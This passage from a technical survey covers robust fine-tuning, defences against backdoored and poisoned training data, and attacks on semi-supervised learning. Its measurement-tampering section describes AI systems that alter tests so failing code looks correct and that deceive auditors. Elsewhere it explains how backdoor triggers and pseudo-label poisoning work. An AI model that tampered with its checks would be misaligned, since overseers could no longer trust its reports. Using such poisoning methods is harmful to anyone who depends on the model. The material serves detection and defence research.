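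If the trainer updates only *v*, then *v* rises to 2 and the model is correct for every input. If the trainer updates everything in small steps, *v* and *b*₁ grow together until their product is 2, at about *v* = 1.25 and *b*₁ = 1.60. But *b*₂ stays at 1, because no training input involves *x*₂. The model now computes 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong for any input in which *x*₂ is not zero. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

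Training the last layer first avoids the problem in this example. Once *v* is 2, no error remains, so updating the whole network changes nothing. With imperfect features, some error remains and the features still change, but less than they would without this first step.

Kumar and colleagues prove that in such linear networks, full fine-tuning from a random last layer leaves an error on unfamiliar inputs at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. Their proof that the two-step order avoids this error assumes perfect features, for which training the last layer alone would be enough. The main evidence for the two-step order is therefore experimental.

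The experiments fit the theory fairly well. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test sets to choose when to stop full fine-tuning, it reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for training the last layer alone. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of shifted ones. The two-step order moved both sets of features about a twentieth as far as full fine-tuning did.

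The advantage of freezing depends on the size of the shift and the quality of the features. Fine-tuning the whole network on sketches gave 55.5% accuracy on photographs, clip art and paintings, while fine-tuning only the last layer gave 79.7%. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set built to resemble CIFAR-10 closely, fine-tuning the whole network was more accurate, at 92.3% against 82.7%. Full fine-tuning could also do better under shift when the pretrained features were weaker.

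### Surgical fine-tuning

Training the last layer first protects the early layers, but these may not be the ones worth keeping when the inputs themselves have changed. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took networks trained on a large source dataset and fine-tuned them on a small labelled set from the target domain, such as 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They updated one block of neighbouring layers at a time and froze the others.

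| Target data | No fine-tuning | All layers | Best block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Entity-30 (same classes, different members) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| CIFAR-10 with the class numbers reversed | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| CelebA (hair colour, no longer correlated with gender) | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

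The early layers needed to change when the inputs were corrupted, and the last layer when the labels changed. The shift in Entity-30 falls between these two cases. Its class "vegetables", for example, contains different vegetables in the two domains, so neither the pixels nor the meaning of the labels has changed uniformly.

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network. The first layer multiplies the input *x* by a matrix *B* and sets negative results to zero. The second layer sums the results, weighted by *v*.

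If a corruption replaces every input *x* by *Ax*, where *A* is an invertible matrix, changing the first layer from *B* to *BA*⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, because *BA*⁻¹*Ax* = *Bx*. For instance, if the corruption halves the brightness, the new first layer doubles its weights. Updating only the last layer may not be enough. Suppose the first layer uses only the first of two input numbers, and a corruption swaps them. The useful number is now in the position that the frozen first layer doesn't use, so no choice of last-layer weights *v* can recover it.

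Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every answer is multiplied by *t*. Multiplying *v* by *t* solves this, but changing only the first layer isn't always enough. If *t* is −1 and all the weights in *v* are positive, the frozen last layer adds up numbers that are never negative, so it cannot produce the negative answers now required.

Updating only some layers can fix a shift, but updating all of them could too, so the case for freezing the rest depends on having little data. Lee and colleagues construct a linear example in which the target inputs include some familiar directions and a few new ones. Updating the first layer alone learns the new directions and leaves the rest intact. Full fine-tuning also changes the last layer, which then no longer fits the first layer in familiar directions missing from the small target set. They prove only that such cases exist. In their CIFAR-10-C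 experiments, the advantage of updating only the first block shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

They also tested the explanation by adding noise to the parameters of a trained CIFAR-10 network. With noise in the first block, retraining only that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. For noise in the later blocks, however, retraining the whole network did almost as well as retraining only the damaged part.

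How much freezing parameters helps on real shifts depends partly on the algorithm used to update the others. For tumour detection at a new hospital (the Camelyon17 task described earlier), updating only the earliest layer of a vision transformer gave 95.6% accuracy, while updating everything gave 92.3%. With AdamW, a different algorithm for updating parameters, the gap shrank to 96.9% against 96.4%, and the model scored 96.2% before it saw any images from the new hospital. On satellite images from Africa, the choice of which layers to update still made a large difference with AdamW. Updating only the last three blocks raised accuracy from 41.7% to 46.1%, while updating everything lowered it to 29.2%.

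Finding the best block by trying each one takes a separate training run per block and some labelled target data to compare the results. Lee and colleagues also propose an automatic method that updates a layer faster when its gradient is large relative to its parameters. On CIFAR-10-C it scored 81.4%, about halfway between the scores for updating all parameters and updating only the best block.

### Surgical fine-tuning without labels

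Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with unlabelled corrupted images, using an existing method called MEMO. For each test image, MEMO makes several altered copies, averages the model's predictions on them, and updates the model to make that average more confident. The updated model then classifies the image. The model can return to its original parameters after every image or keep the updates.

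| Layers updated | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, kept | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First two layers (CIFAR) or first block (ImageNet) | 69.0% | 75.5% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

When the model kept its updates, changing every layer reduced ImageNet-C accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while changing only the first block raised it to 49.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, updating all layers still helped slightly, but updating the first two helped four times as much. (Why unlabelled updates can make a model collapse is the subject of a later section.)

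When the model was reset after a single update on each image, updating all layers worked best on both datasets. Freezing therefore seems to help by limiting the damage that builds up over many updates.

The 1.8% comes from a harsh test. The model processed one image at a time, and Lee and colleagues took the step size from earlier work in which the model reset after every image. A smaller step might have avoided the collapse. The test also used only 2,000 images per corruption. Freezing most of the network is also not always safe. On foggy ImageNet images, updating only the first layer lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 46.5%, though updating the whole first block did not lower it. Freezing also failed to give the expected results with Tent, a method that already updates only the normalisation layers.

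### A frozen copy as the teacher

Freezing can also preserve what a model does while all its parameters change. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains the new one to reproduce the copy's output. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, called features, that point in similar directions when the text fits the image. It classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on the specific classes.

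The original CLIP has practically no adversarial robustness. An earlier method, TeCoA, fine-tunes the image encoder on perturbed ImageNet images and their labels. This ties the encoder to the 1,000 ImageNet classes and can distort its features for everything else. The method in *Robust CLIP*, called FARE, uses no labels. For each image *x* it minimises

*L*(*x*) = max ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*₀(*x*)‖²

where *f* is the encoder in training, *f*₀ is the frozen original, and the maximum is over all permitted perturbed copies *x*′. The new encoder thus learns to give even the worst perturbed copy the features that the original encoder gives the clean image. As in robust self-training, the trainer needs the clean image to compute a reliable target.

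CLIP's classifications stay close to the old ones if the new features do. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity between an image and any text changes by at most twice the distance the image's features move, divided by their original length. For example, if the features originally have length 10 and move by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The table shows average accuracy on 13 datasets that neither method trained on. The attacks are two of the four in AutoAttack.

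| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE kept about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training strength. Their robust accuracy was similar, except when models trained at 2/255 faced a stronger attack. TeCoA was better on ImageNet itself. When both were trained and attacked at 4/255, its robust accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 33.3% for FARE, so labels do help on the classes they cover.

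Matching the old features on ImageNet photographs does not preserve them on every kind of image. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with FARE at 2/255. This is probably feature distortion again, since satellite images look very different from most of the images used for fine-tuning.

Because the features change little on ordinary images, the new encoder can replace the old one in a larger system without retraining the rest. LLaVA, for example, passes CLIP's features to a language model that describes images. With the original encoder, perturbations of 4/255 made LLaVA produce a sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 attempts. None of the attempts succeeded with FARE or TeCoA encoders trained at 4/255, and FARE gave better descriptions of clean images than TeCoA.

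In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (April 2026), Xing, Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning should instead resemble CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million captioned images from the web. It perturbs the images and trains the image encoder to match each one to its own caption rather than to the other captions in the batch. The captions act as labels, but nobody has to write them for this purpose. AdvFLYP freezes only the text encoder.

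They compared the methods on a smaller version of CLIP, with perturbations of 1/255 in training and testing. These are averages over 14 datasets:

| Encoder | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with a penalty on features | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties on features and predictions | 55.8% | 37.7% |

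Among the fine-tuned models, FARE has the best clean accuracy and AdvFLYP has the best robust accuracy. The full version of AdvFLYP has higher overall accuracy than FARE if more than about 18% of the images are adversarial, by the same calculation used above for the two modes of a vision transformer.

The two penalties again use a frozen copy of CLIP. The first keeps the features of a perturbed image close to the frozen copy's features for the same perturbed image and to the current model's features for the clean image. This recovered about two fifths of the clean accuracy that AdvFLYP had lost, without reducing robustness. The second does the same for the predicted matches between images and captions, and mainly improved robustness.

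FARE was almost as robust as TeCoA in the experiments by Schlarmann and colleagues but trailed it by 11 points in those by Xing and colleagues, who used a smaller network and searched for training perturbations in two steps instead of ten. Either change could have weakened FARE, so its low robustness in this comparison may not carry over to larger models.

### Which parameters to train

Even fine-tuning on clean images changes a model's robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) followed 231 models through ordinary fine-tuning and attacked them at regular intervals with perturbations of 1/255. On Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, clean accuracy with several of the methods rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%, a decline that a trainer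 tracking only clean accuracy would miss.

The study compared seven choices of which parameters to train. It scored each choice by the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy reached during training, with higher scores being better.

| Parameters trained | CIFAR-10 | Caltech256 | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Last layer only | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Offsets only (BitFit) | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
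| Small added modules (Adapter) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Compressed added modules (Compacter) | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Li and colleagues conclude that updating offsets suits simple tasks, while harder tasks need changes in or near the attention layers, where a transformer passes information between parts of the image. The scores support the claim about simple tasks better than the one about harder tasks. On the harder tasks, BitFit came within 0.01 of Compacter, and Adapter, which also works near the attention layers, did worse than updating all the parameters.

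Accuracy on shifted images rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. Training only the last layer gave the lowest accuracy on shifted images, 61% on average, and updating all the parameters gave the highest, 73%. This contradicts the results of Kumar and colleagues on the same family of images, where training only the last layer did much better under shift. The experiments used different pretrained networks and versions of the dataset, and Li and colleagues recorded the best accuracy reached at any point in training. Neither freezing the features nor updating all the parameters is always best for shifted inputs.

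The choice of which parameters to freeze also arises when a deployed model adapts to unlabelled inputs. Many methods, including Tent, update only the learned scales and offsets in the normalisation layers. In *AcTTA*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) question this and instead train the activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers, such as setting every negative value to zero. AcTTA can move each function's threshold away from zero and change its slope on either side. These adjustments start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

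The table shows error rates with Tent's training objective on corrupted images. The convolutional network uses batch normalisation, and the transformer normalises each image separately.

| Parameters updated | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10-C | Vision transformer, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 62.1% |
| Normalisation only (Tent) | 18.5% | 53.9% |
| Normalisation and activation | 18.1% | 52.4% |
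| Activation only | 17.0% | 55.3% |

The best choice of which parameters to freeze depends on the network. Kim and colleagues suggest that in the convolutional network, the two kinds of parameter have overlapping effects, and that changing the scales and offsets amplifies errors in the batch statistics. But the activation-only version also took steps ten times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of parameters.

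A separate test on CIFAR-100-C varied the step size. With the best setting for each method and batches of 128 images, AcTTA's error was 34.6% and Tent's was 35.3%. With the largest steps and batches of four, AcTTA's error was 55.9% and Tent's was 98.5%. The best step size is hard to find without labels, so AcTTA's tolerance of poor settings may matter more than its small gain in accuracy.

The same researchers had earlier tried freezing the whole pretrained network. In *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2025) insert small new layers near the input and update only those. With Tent's objective and batches of two images, this lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 82.6% with Tent's usual updates to 37.1%, but a simpler batch-normalisation baseline had an error of 32.9%. On ImageNet-C with batches of 16, a ResNet-50 had an error of 71.0% with the new layers and 63.6%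 with Tent's usual updates. With batches of two, the error was 93.1% with the new layers, 96.3% with Tent's usual updates and 82.0% with no adaptation.

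## Inferring which training samples were manipulated

Trainers often use labelled data that someone else collected, and some samples may have been manipulated with no record of which ones. The usual remedy is to split the dataset. Samples that look untouched go into a clean pool and keep their labels. The rest go into a polluted pool, where the trainer discards the labels but keeps the inputs. The model is then trained semi-supervised, with a supervised loss *L*ₛ on the clean pool and an unsupervised loss *L*ᵤ on the polluted pool. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes several earlier defences in these terms.

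### Why discarding the label helps

Most of this research concerns backdoors. In the standard attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small square in the corner, to a few training images and changes their labels to a target class. If the target is "cat", a frog, a truck and a ship with the square are all labelled "cat". The square is the only thing they have in common, so the model learns to predict "cat" when the square is present. The model still classifies ordinary images correctly, so its accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the attack. Testers also measure attack success, the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added.

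If an attacker adds a square to a picture of a frog and labels it "cat", the false information is in the label. Removing the label leaves an unlabelled picture of a frog with a blemish. If the model then gives the picture the pseudo-label "frog", training on it teaches the model to ignore the square. But a model that already has the backdoor will label the picture "cat", and training on that label will reinforce the backdoor. The trainer therefore has to make sure the model hasn't learned the backdoor before pseudo-labelling begins.

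In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class and leaves their correct labels in place. Discarding these labels should help less, because even a correct pseudo-label connects the trigger to the target. (An attacker can also poison data that never had labels, as the next section explains.)

### The link to noisy labels

Splitting comes from research on noisy labels, which are wrong by accident. Networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so a sample with a low loss early in training probably has the right label. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) keeps the labels of such samples and treats the others as unlabelled.

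With backdoors, treating low-loss samples as clean can select poisoned ones. A trigger is a regular pattern that is easier to learn than an object's shape, so the loss on poisoned samples often falls first. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) therefore treats low-loss samples as suspect. It sets aside a few samples with the lowest loss in the early epochs, trains on the rest, and then trains the model to unlearn the ones it set aside. Decoupled training still treats low-loss samples as clean, but it changes the features so that a poisoned sample looks like an ordinary labelling mistake.

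### Decoupled training

In a network trained on the given labels, poisoned images form a cluster of their own, as Huang, Li and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022). In a network trained without labels, they lie close to other images of their true class. No label pulls them together, and the heavy distortions used in this kind of training damage the trigger. The defence builds on this difference:

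1. Remove all labels and train every layer except the final classifier by contrastive learning.
2. Freeze those layers and train the classifier on all the samples with their given labels.
3. Rank the samples by loss and keep the labels of the half with the lowest loss.
4. Fine-tune the whole network with MixMatch, using the other half as unlabelled data.

After the second step, a poisoned frog labelled "cat" lies among frogs mostly labelled "frog". The classifier therefore tends to predict "frog", which gives the false label a high loss. To widen the gap between the losses of poisoned and clean samples, Huang and colleagues use symmetric cross-entropy, a loss from noisy-label research that adds a second term with the label and the prediction swapped.

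They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, or 2.5% for the clean-label attack.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, decoupled | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square (BadNets) | 94.9% | 92.4% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Faint overlaid picture (Blend) | 94.1% | 92.2% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 94.3% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
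| Clean-label | 94.8% | 91.5% | 99.2% | 0.3% |

The defence cost two to three and a half points of clean accuracy here and almost nothing on a subset of ImageNet.

Most of the protection comes from the label-free features. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with features from supervised training and kept the other steps, attack success with the small square stayed at 100%. With label-free features and no split, attack success was about 5%, but clean accuracy was only 82%. The split and the final fine-tuning brought clean accuracy back to 92.4% and reduced attack success to 1%.

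Gao and colleagues retested the method on 18 combinations of attack and dataset. Attack success was below 1% in 13 but at least 99.9% in four. One of those four was the faint overlay on ImageNet images, for which Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.2%. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to the second step, which trains the classifier on every given label, including the false ones, and can therefore plant the backdoor itself.

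### Adaptive splitting

Gao and colleagues avoid that step by starting from a trusted set, a small set of samples known to be clean and correctly labelled. They use ten images per class. Everything else starts in the polluted pool, and the model trains on both pools with MixMatch. At every epoch, the method chooses the clean pool again:

1. Up to epoch 60, it takes the images with the lowest loss in each class. The quota starts at ten per class and rises by ten every five epochs. Equal quotas prevent a few easy classes from filling the small pool.
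2. From epoch 60 to 90, it takes the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. The target class contains the poisoned images, so it no longer has to fill a fixed quota.
3. From epoch 90 to 120, it also adds clean images that are hard to learn.

Loss alone cannot distinguish hard clean images from poisoned ones, because an unusual frog and a poisoned one can both have a high loss. Gao and colleagues instead measure how quickly the model learns each image. They train a temporary copy of the model for one epoch on all the given labels and compare each image's loss before and after. Because the trigger is easy to learn, the loss on a poisoned image might fall from 5.0 to 0.1, while the loss on an unusual frog falls only to 4.2. They add the images with the smallest drop to the clean pool and discard the copy.

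The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, averaged over six attacks.

| Dataset | No defence | Anti-backdoor learning | Decoupled training | Adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 2.1% | 91.5% / 17.0% | 93.3% / 1.1% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% / 99.9% | 95.9% / 0.6% | 90.8% / 33.4% | 97.0% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 80.0% / 90.1% | 80.2% / 0.5% | 82.0% / 18.4% | 82.7% / 0.3% |

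Adaptive splitting was also faster than decoupled training, taking 2.8 hours on CIFAR-10 compared with 12.7. Anti-backdoor learning took less than an hour, but Gao and colleagues had to tune it to get these results. Without its stage for hard images, adaptive splitting reached only about 80% clean accuracy. When the clean pool grew too quickly at the start, it took in many poisoned images and the defence failed.

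The defence can still work when the trusted set contains a few poisoned images. With up to three among the 100, the attack success rate stayed below 5% for all four attacks tested. With four, it rose to 99.9% for the faint overlay and 98.9% for the clean-label attack, though the defence still worked against the other two. A trainer who checks 100 images by eye could easily miss four faint overlays.

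Both groups also tested their defence against attackers who knew how it worked and designed a trigger to defeat it. The attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against decoupled training and 1.4% of the time against adaptive splitting. In each case, the attacker had optimised the trigger on a separate network. The trigger probably did not carry over to the network the defender trained, so a stronger attacker might do better.

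### When the split is wrong

Two measures describe the quality of a split. Precision is the share of the clean pool that is really clean. Recall is the share of all clean samples that the pool contains. Suppose 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned and 47,500 are clean:

| Clean pool | Clean images | Poisoned images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 23,750 | 1,250 | 95.0% | 50.0% |
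| Strict filter | 24,950 | 50 | 99.8% | 52.5% |
| Generous filter | 44,500 | 500 | 98.9% | 93.7% |

When recall is low, the trainer loses correct labels, but the images remain in use and pseudo-labels can replace many of the lost labels. Low precision is more dangerous because false labels stay in the supervised loss. The number of poisoned images in the clean pool is a better measure of this danger than precision, which makes it look small. The two filters differ in precision by less than one percentage point, yet the more permissive one lets through ten times as many poisoned images, and even a random split has a precision of 95%.

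### Splitting without a trusted set

Decoupled training and anti-backdoor learning need no trusted samples. Gao and colleagues also tested a version of their method that starts from 100 clean ImageNet images instead of CIFAR-10 ones. Clean accuracy was 92% to 93%, and attack success was below 4%.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, allow one network to learn the backdoor and use that network to protect another. After one epoch on the whole dataset, the first network, the victim, already makes predictions with lower entropy on images with the trigger than on the others, so images with low prediction entropy are suspected of containing it. The filter for irrelevant images described earlier discards those with high entropy instead, so neither rule suits every kind of contamination. The victim then trains only on the suspected images, which makes it better at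 detecting the trigger.

The second network, the beneficiary, trains on the remaining images. The method blends the region that most influences the network's answer with the same region of another image, which tends to break up any trigger that the filter missed. Later, the beneficiary also trains on the suspects, using its own pseudo-labels minus the victim's predictions. If the beneficiary labels a poisoned frog "cat" and the victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, only 0.02 of the label remains. For a clean frog, the victim usually answers wrongly, so the subtraction hardly changes the label "frog".

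Zhu and colleagues added these parts one at a time on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned. The figures are attack success rates. The dynamic attack uses a different trigger for each image.

| Defence | Small square | Faint overlay | Warping | Dynamic | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Filtering only | 10.0% | 76.7% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 2.7% |
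| With blending | 0.4% | 1.4% | 25.2% | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| With pseudo-labelled suspects | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 28.8% | 3.3% |
| With subtraction for suspects | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| With subtraction for all images | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Filtering alone left three of the five attacks largely intact, because enough poisoned images got through to plant the backdoor. Pseudo-labelling the suspect images greatly reduced attack success for the warping and dynamic attacks, but slightly raised it for the small square and clean-label attacks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the increase to poisoned images that the beneficiary had assigned to the target class. The full method had a clean accuracy of about 94%, within a percentage point of undefended training.

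In their own test of decoupled training, this clean-label attack succeeded 91% of the time and another 98% on ImageNet images. Decoupled training would be expected to fail like this if discarding a correct label offers little protection, though Huang and colleagues got good results against a similar attack.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) applies a similar idea inside one network by adding a decoy branch that learns the backdoor. During training on CIFAR-10, attack success fell to 0% in the main branch and stayed at 100% in the decoy. The training loss separates the two branches in both their features and their predictions, and the defence failed against most attacks when the loss separated them in only one of these.

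### Choosing a detector

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) provides independent evidence for using features learned without the labels. The paper studies FLIP, an attack that alters only the labels of training images. On CIFAR-10, changing 3% of the labels made a trigger work at test time on 99.7% of images from the class under attack.

One of their detectors checks whether an image's label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a random altered sample looks more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. In an attack that makes the model classify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 on the poisoned model's features, 0.967 on those of DINOv2 (a public image model trained without labels), and 0.995 on those of a network trained on the correct labels. Supervised features can work very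 well, but fitting the false labels leaves them nearly useless for this check.

A better detection score did not always lead to a safer model. Dey and Islam used several detectors on the DINOv2 features, deleted the same number of suspicious images with each, and trained a new model on the rest. These are the results for the attack on dogs, where the undefended model had 89.3% clean accuracy and 94.7% attack success:

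| Detector | AUROC | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with neighbours | 0.967 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning, an established noisy-label method | 0.959 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Similarity to class averages | 0.951 | 92.0% | 25.7% |

The detector that compares samples with class averages had the lowest AUROC but produced the best model. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but the trainer acts only on the highest-ranked samples, and this detector placed more of the altered samples among them. When the attacker knew about the detector and chose labels to evade it, it found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour check found 58.5%.

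Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images instead of keeping them without labels, so their experiments do not test the semi-supervised half of the remedy. Their results do suggest judging a split by the model trained on it.

### Measurement tampering

The same problem arises when labels come from measurements. A developer who cannot easily judge a program may label it correct if it passes its tests, but the AI system that wrote it may have changed the tests to make it pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which a system manipulates several measurements to make a failure look like a success.

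Roger and colleagues built four text datasets. In the simplest, each input is Python code in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that contains a diamond. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code has already overwritten the remaining two checks. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone, which they call a fake positive.

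The training data has two parts. A trusted set of 5,000 simple examples contains no tampering, so its measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set has 20,000 more complex examples:

| Measurements | Diamond | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Present | 8,000 |
| All positive | Gone | 2,000 |
| Contradictory | Not used as a label | 3,000 |
| All negative | Gone | 7,000 |

If the trainer simply believed the measurements, a fifth of the untrusted positives would have the wrong label.

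Labelled examples of tampering in the trusted set would make it easier to learn what tampering looks like. Roger and colleagues leave them out because labelling them would require another check, such as human inspection, and they want methods that work even if tampering can fool that check too. It may also be too hard for people to construct successful tampering that they still understand well enough to label. Without such examples, "the diamond is present" and "all measurements are positive" agree throughout the trusted set, so a classifier could learn either rule. The trusted images in adaptive splitting pose less of a problem because they come from the same distribution as the other clean images.

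The simplest methods fine-tune a language model on the trusted set alone, or on all the data with the measurements as labels. Roger and colleagues compared these with several others, most of which use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal representations of a model trained to predict the measurements:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with contradictory measurements.
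- Dirtiness probing trains it to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look less like the trusted ones than real positives do.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction that separates positive from negative measurements in the untrusted set, then trains the probe on the trusted set.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model itself. For untrusted examples with only positive measurements, it drops the combined label "all positive" but keeps the individual measurements.

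Exclusion fine-tuning is the closest to the splitting defences, because it discards the labels that tampering could have falsified.

The metric is again AUROC, here the probability that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake one. On the diamond data, probing for evidence of tampering reached 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The trainer also needs a threshold, and can estimate one without true labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores. When Roger and colleagues aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

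The other datasets were harder. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best method on stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor and on questions about altered texts, but it performed much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. On the most realistic dataset, where the measurements are a program's test results, no method clearly beat the simple ones.

A likely reason is that evidence probing depends on failed tampering leaving contradictions behind. In the vault, contradictory measurements usually mean that something interfered with them, but a program that passes some tests and fails others usually has a bug, so the probe learns to recognise bugs. All four datasets are also fixed, and none involved an AI system trying to avoid detection. Such a system could make the task harder.

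Few researchers seem to have used the benchmark at first. A reader's review of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, counted only two citations. Related work has continued with EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, which trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and by an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". A simple anomaly detector distinguished the two behaviours with an average AUROC of 0.95. This task is probably easier than detecting tampering, because the name in the prompt always marks the change.

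*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same ambiguity for spurious features that fit every labelled example, like the digit colours described earlier. The method learns several rules that fit the labelled data but disagree on some other inputs. In the vault example, one rule might depend on the diamond and another on the measurements. The trainer would still need further evidence to choose between them.

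## Unlabelled data supplied by an attacker

The splitting defences described above discard labels that an attacker may have falsified, but an unlabelled pool has no labels to discard. The model gives each input a pseudo-label based on its content, so anyone who can choose some of the inputs can influence their pseudo-labels. Irrelevant images that enter a pool by accident also mislead a model, but an attacker can choose images that all push it towards the same mistake.

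### How an attacker steers pseudo-labels

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes an attack that makes a model misclassify a chosen test image. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a dog as "bird". The attacker adds the photograph to the unlabelled pool, along with a series of images that change gradually from a labelled bird into this dog. The model soon learns to classify the bird correctly and gives the same label to the next image in the series. Training on that pseudo-label makes the model more confident that the following image is also a bird, and the label spreads through the series until it reaches the dog. In one run, the model classified the first image correctly after ten epochs and misclassified the last one by epoch 80. Gradual self-training, described earlier, works the same way, except that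 here the attacker creates the gradual shift and the correct label changes from "bird" to "dog" during it.

The table shows how many of eight attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the unlabelled data. The models trained with 40 labels each on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1,000 on STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled photographs.

| Learning method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
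| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Overall, 67% of the attacks succeeded, and 91% did when the attacker controlled 0.5% of the data. Clean accuracy did not fall. In these attacks, the attacker was assumed to know at least one labelled training image. When the attacker knew none, about half of the attacks succeeded with 1% of the data.

More accurate learning methods were easier to attack. Attacks rarely succeeded against older methods with about 60% accuracy, and the newer methods became more resistant when Carlini deliberately trained them less well. A method that learns more from unlabelled images probably also learns more from the attacker's images. Additional labels made only some methods more resistant. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, one of eight attacks succeeded against MixMatch and seven of eight against FixMatch.

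Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, planted a backdoor, which affects any image containing a trigger pattern. If the target class is "horse", the attacker adds a faint version of the pattern to real photographs of horses. The model correctly labels them "horse" and then learns to rely on the pattern, because it is the same in every poisoned image and easier to learn than the shape of a horse. A more accurate teacher does not prevent this, because the attack works even when all these pseudo-labels are correct.

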